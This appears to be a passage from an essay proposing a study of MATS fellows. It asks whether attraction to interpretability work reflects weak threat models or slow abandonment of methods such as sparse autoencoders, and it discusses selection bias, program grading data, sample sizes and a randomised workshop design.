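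This part of the study should cover every MATS applicant, including those the program rejects. If MATS admits people who are either very enthusiastic about research or very thoughtful about risk, the two qualities will seem to conflict among its fellows even if they are unrelated among applicants. Fellows with little enthusiasm would mostly be thoughtful about risk, because otherwise MATS wouldn't have admitted them. A critic who only ever met fellows could sincerely but mistakenly conclude that enthusiasts don't think about harm.

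Fellows would answer the questions again after one year and three years, and the researchers would record what each fellow was working on. "Staying too long" is the hardest part of the charge to test, because it requires a standard for when someone should have left. The researchers could look at how people react to bad news about their own method. MATS has graded research plans since winter 2023-24, so it could check whether fellows with better marks for their threat models were quicker to stop training sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind reported disappointing results. Some fellows might have switched quickly only because they were following a famous team, so the researchers would need to ask people why they moved.

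The overall grades for these plans would not be enough. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) compares them with mentors' evaluations in three later cohorts. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correlations with whether a fellow later published anything were close to zero. The grades may be mostly noise. It may also be that a good plan for reducing risk has little to do with impressing a mentor or publishing a paper, which is roughly what Wentworth would expect.

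Mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" and knowledge of AI safety, so a study could use those two ratings on their own. The study couldn't rely on applications to predict these ratings. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) finds that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' overall evaluations, depending on the cohort. MATS's 2025 alumni survey recorded where people worked, but the published results don't connect this with their original subject or their motives.

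The study would need more than one cohort. Suppose 60% of the comparison group had a clear threat model and only 40% of interpretability entrants did. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS's summer 2026 cohort had about 120 places, and if a quarter of them were in interpretability, it would take at least four such cohorts to recruit 97 interpretability entrants. At three cohorts a year, recruitment would take over a year, and the follow-up would take another three years.

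An experiment could show whether thinking about threat models changes what people do. MATS already teaches fellows to identify threat models. It could give a random half of them a workshop on the subject before they choose a project, and the other half the same workshop afterwards. *Randomization's capacity for flexibility*, from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials, describes a similar approach for Pursuit, a job-training programme. J-PAL designed it to spread random assignment over several years and cohorts, and to keep working even if Pursuit changed how it admitted people.

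If the early workshop led many more fellows to choose work outside interpretability, Segerie's account of his own career would probably apply to others. If they chose the same projects but could explain them better, the puzzle's attraction would look fairly harmless.
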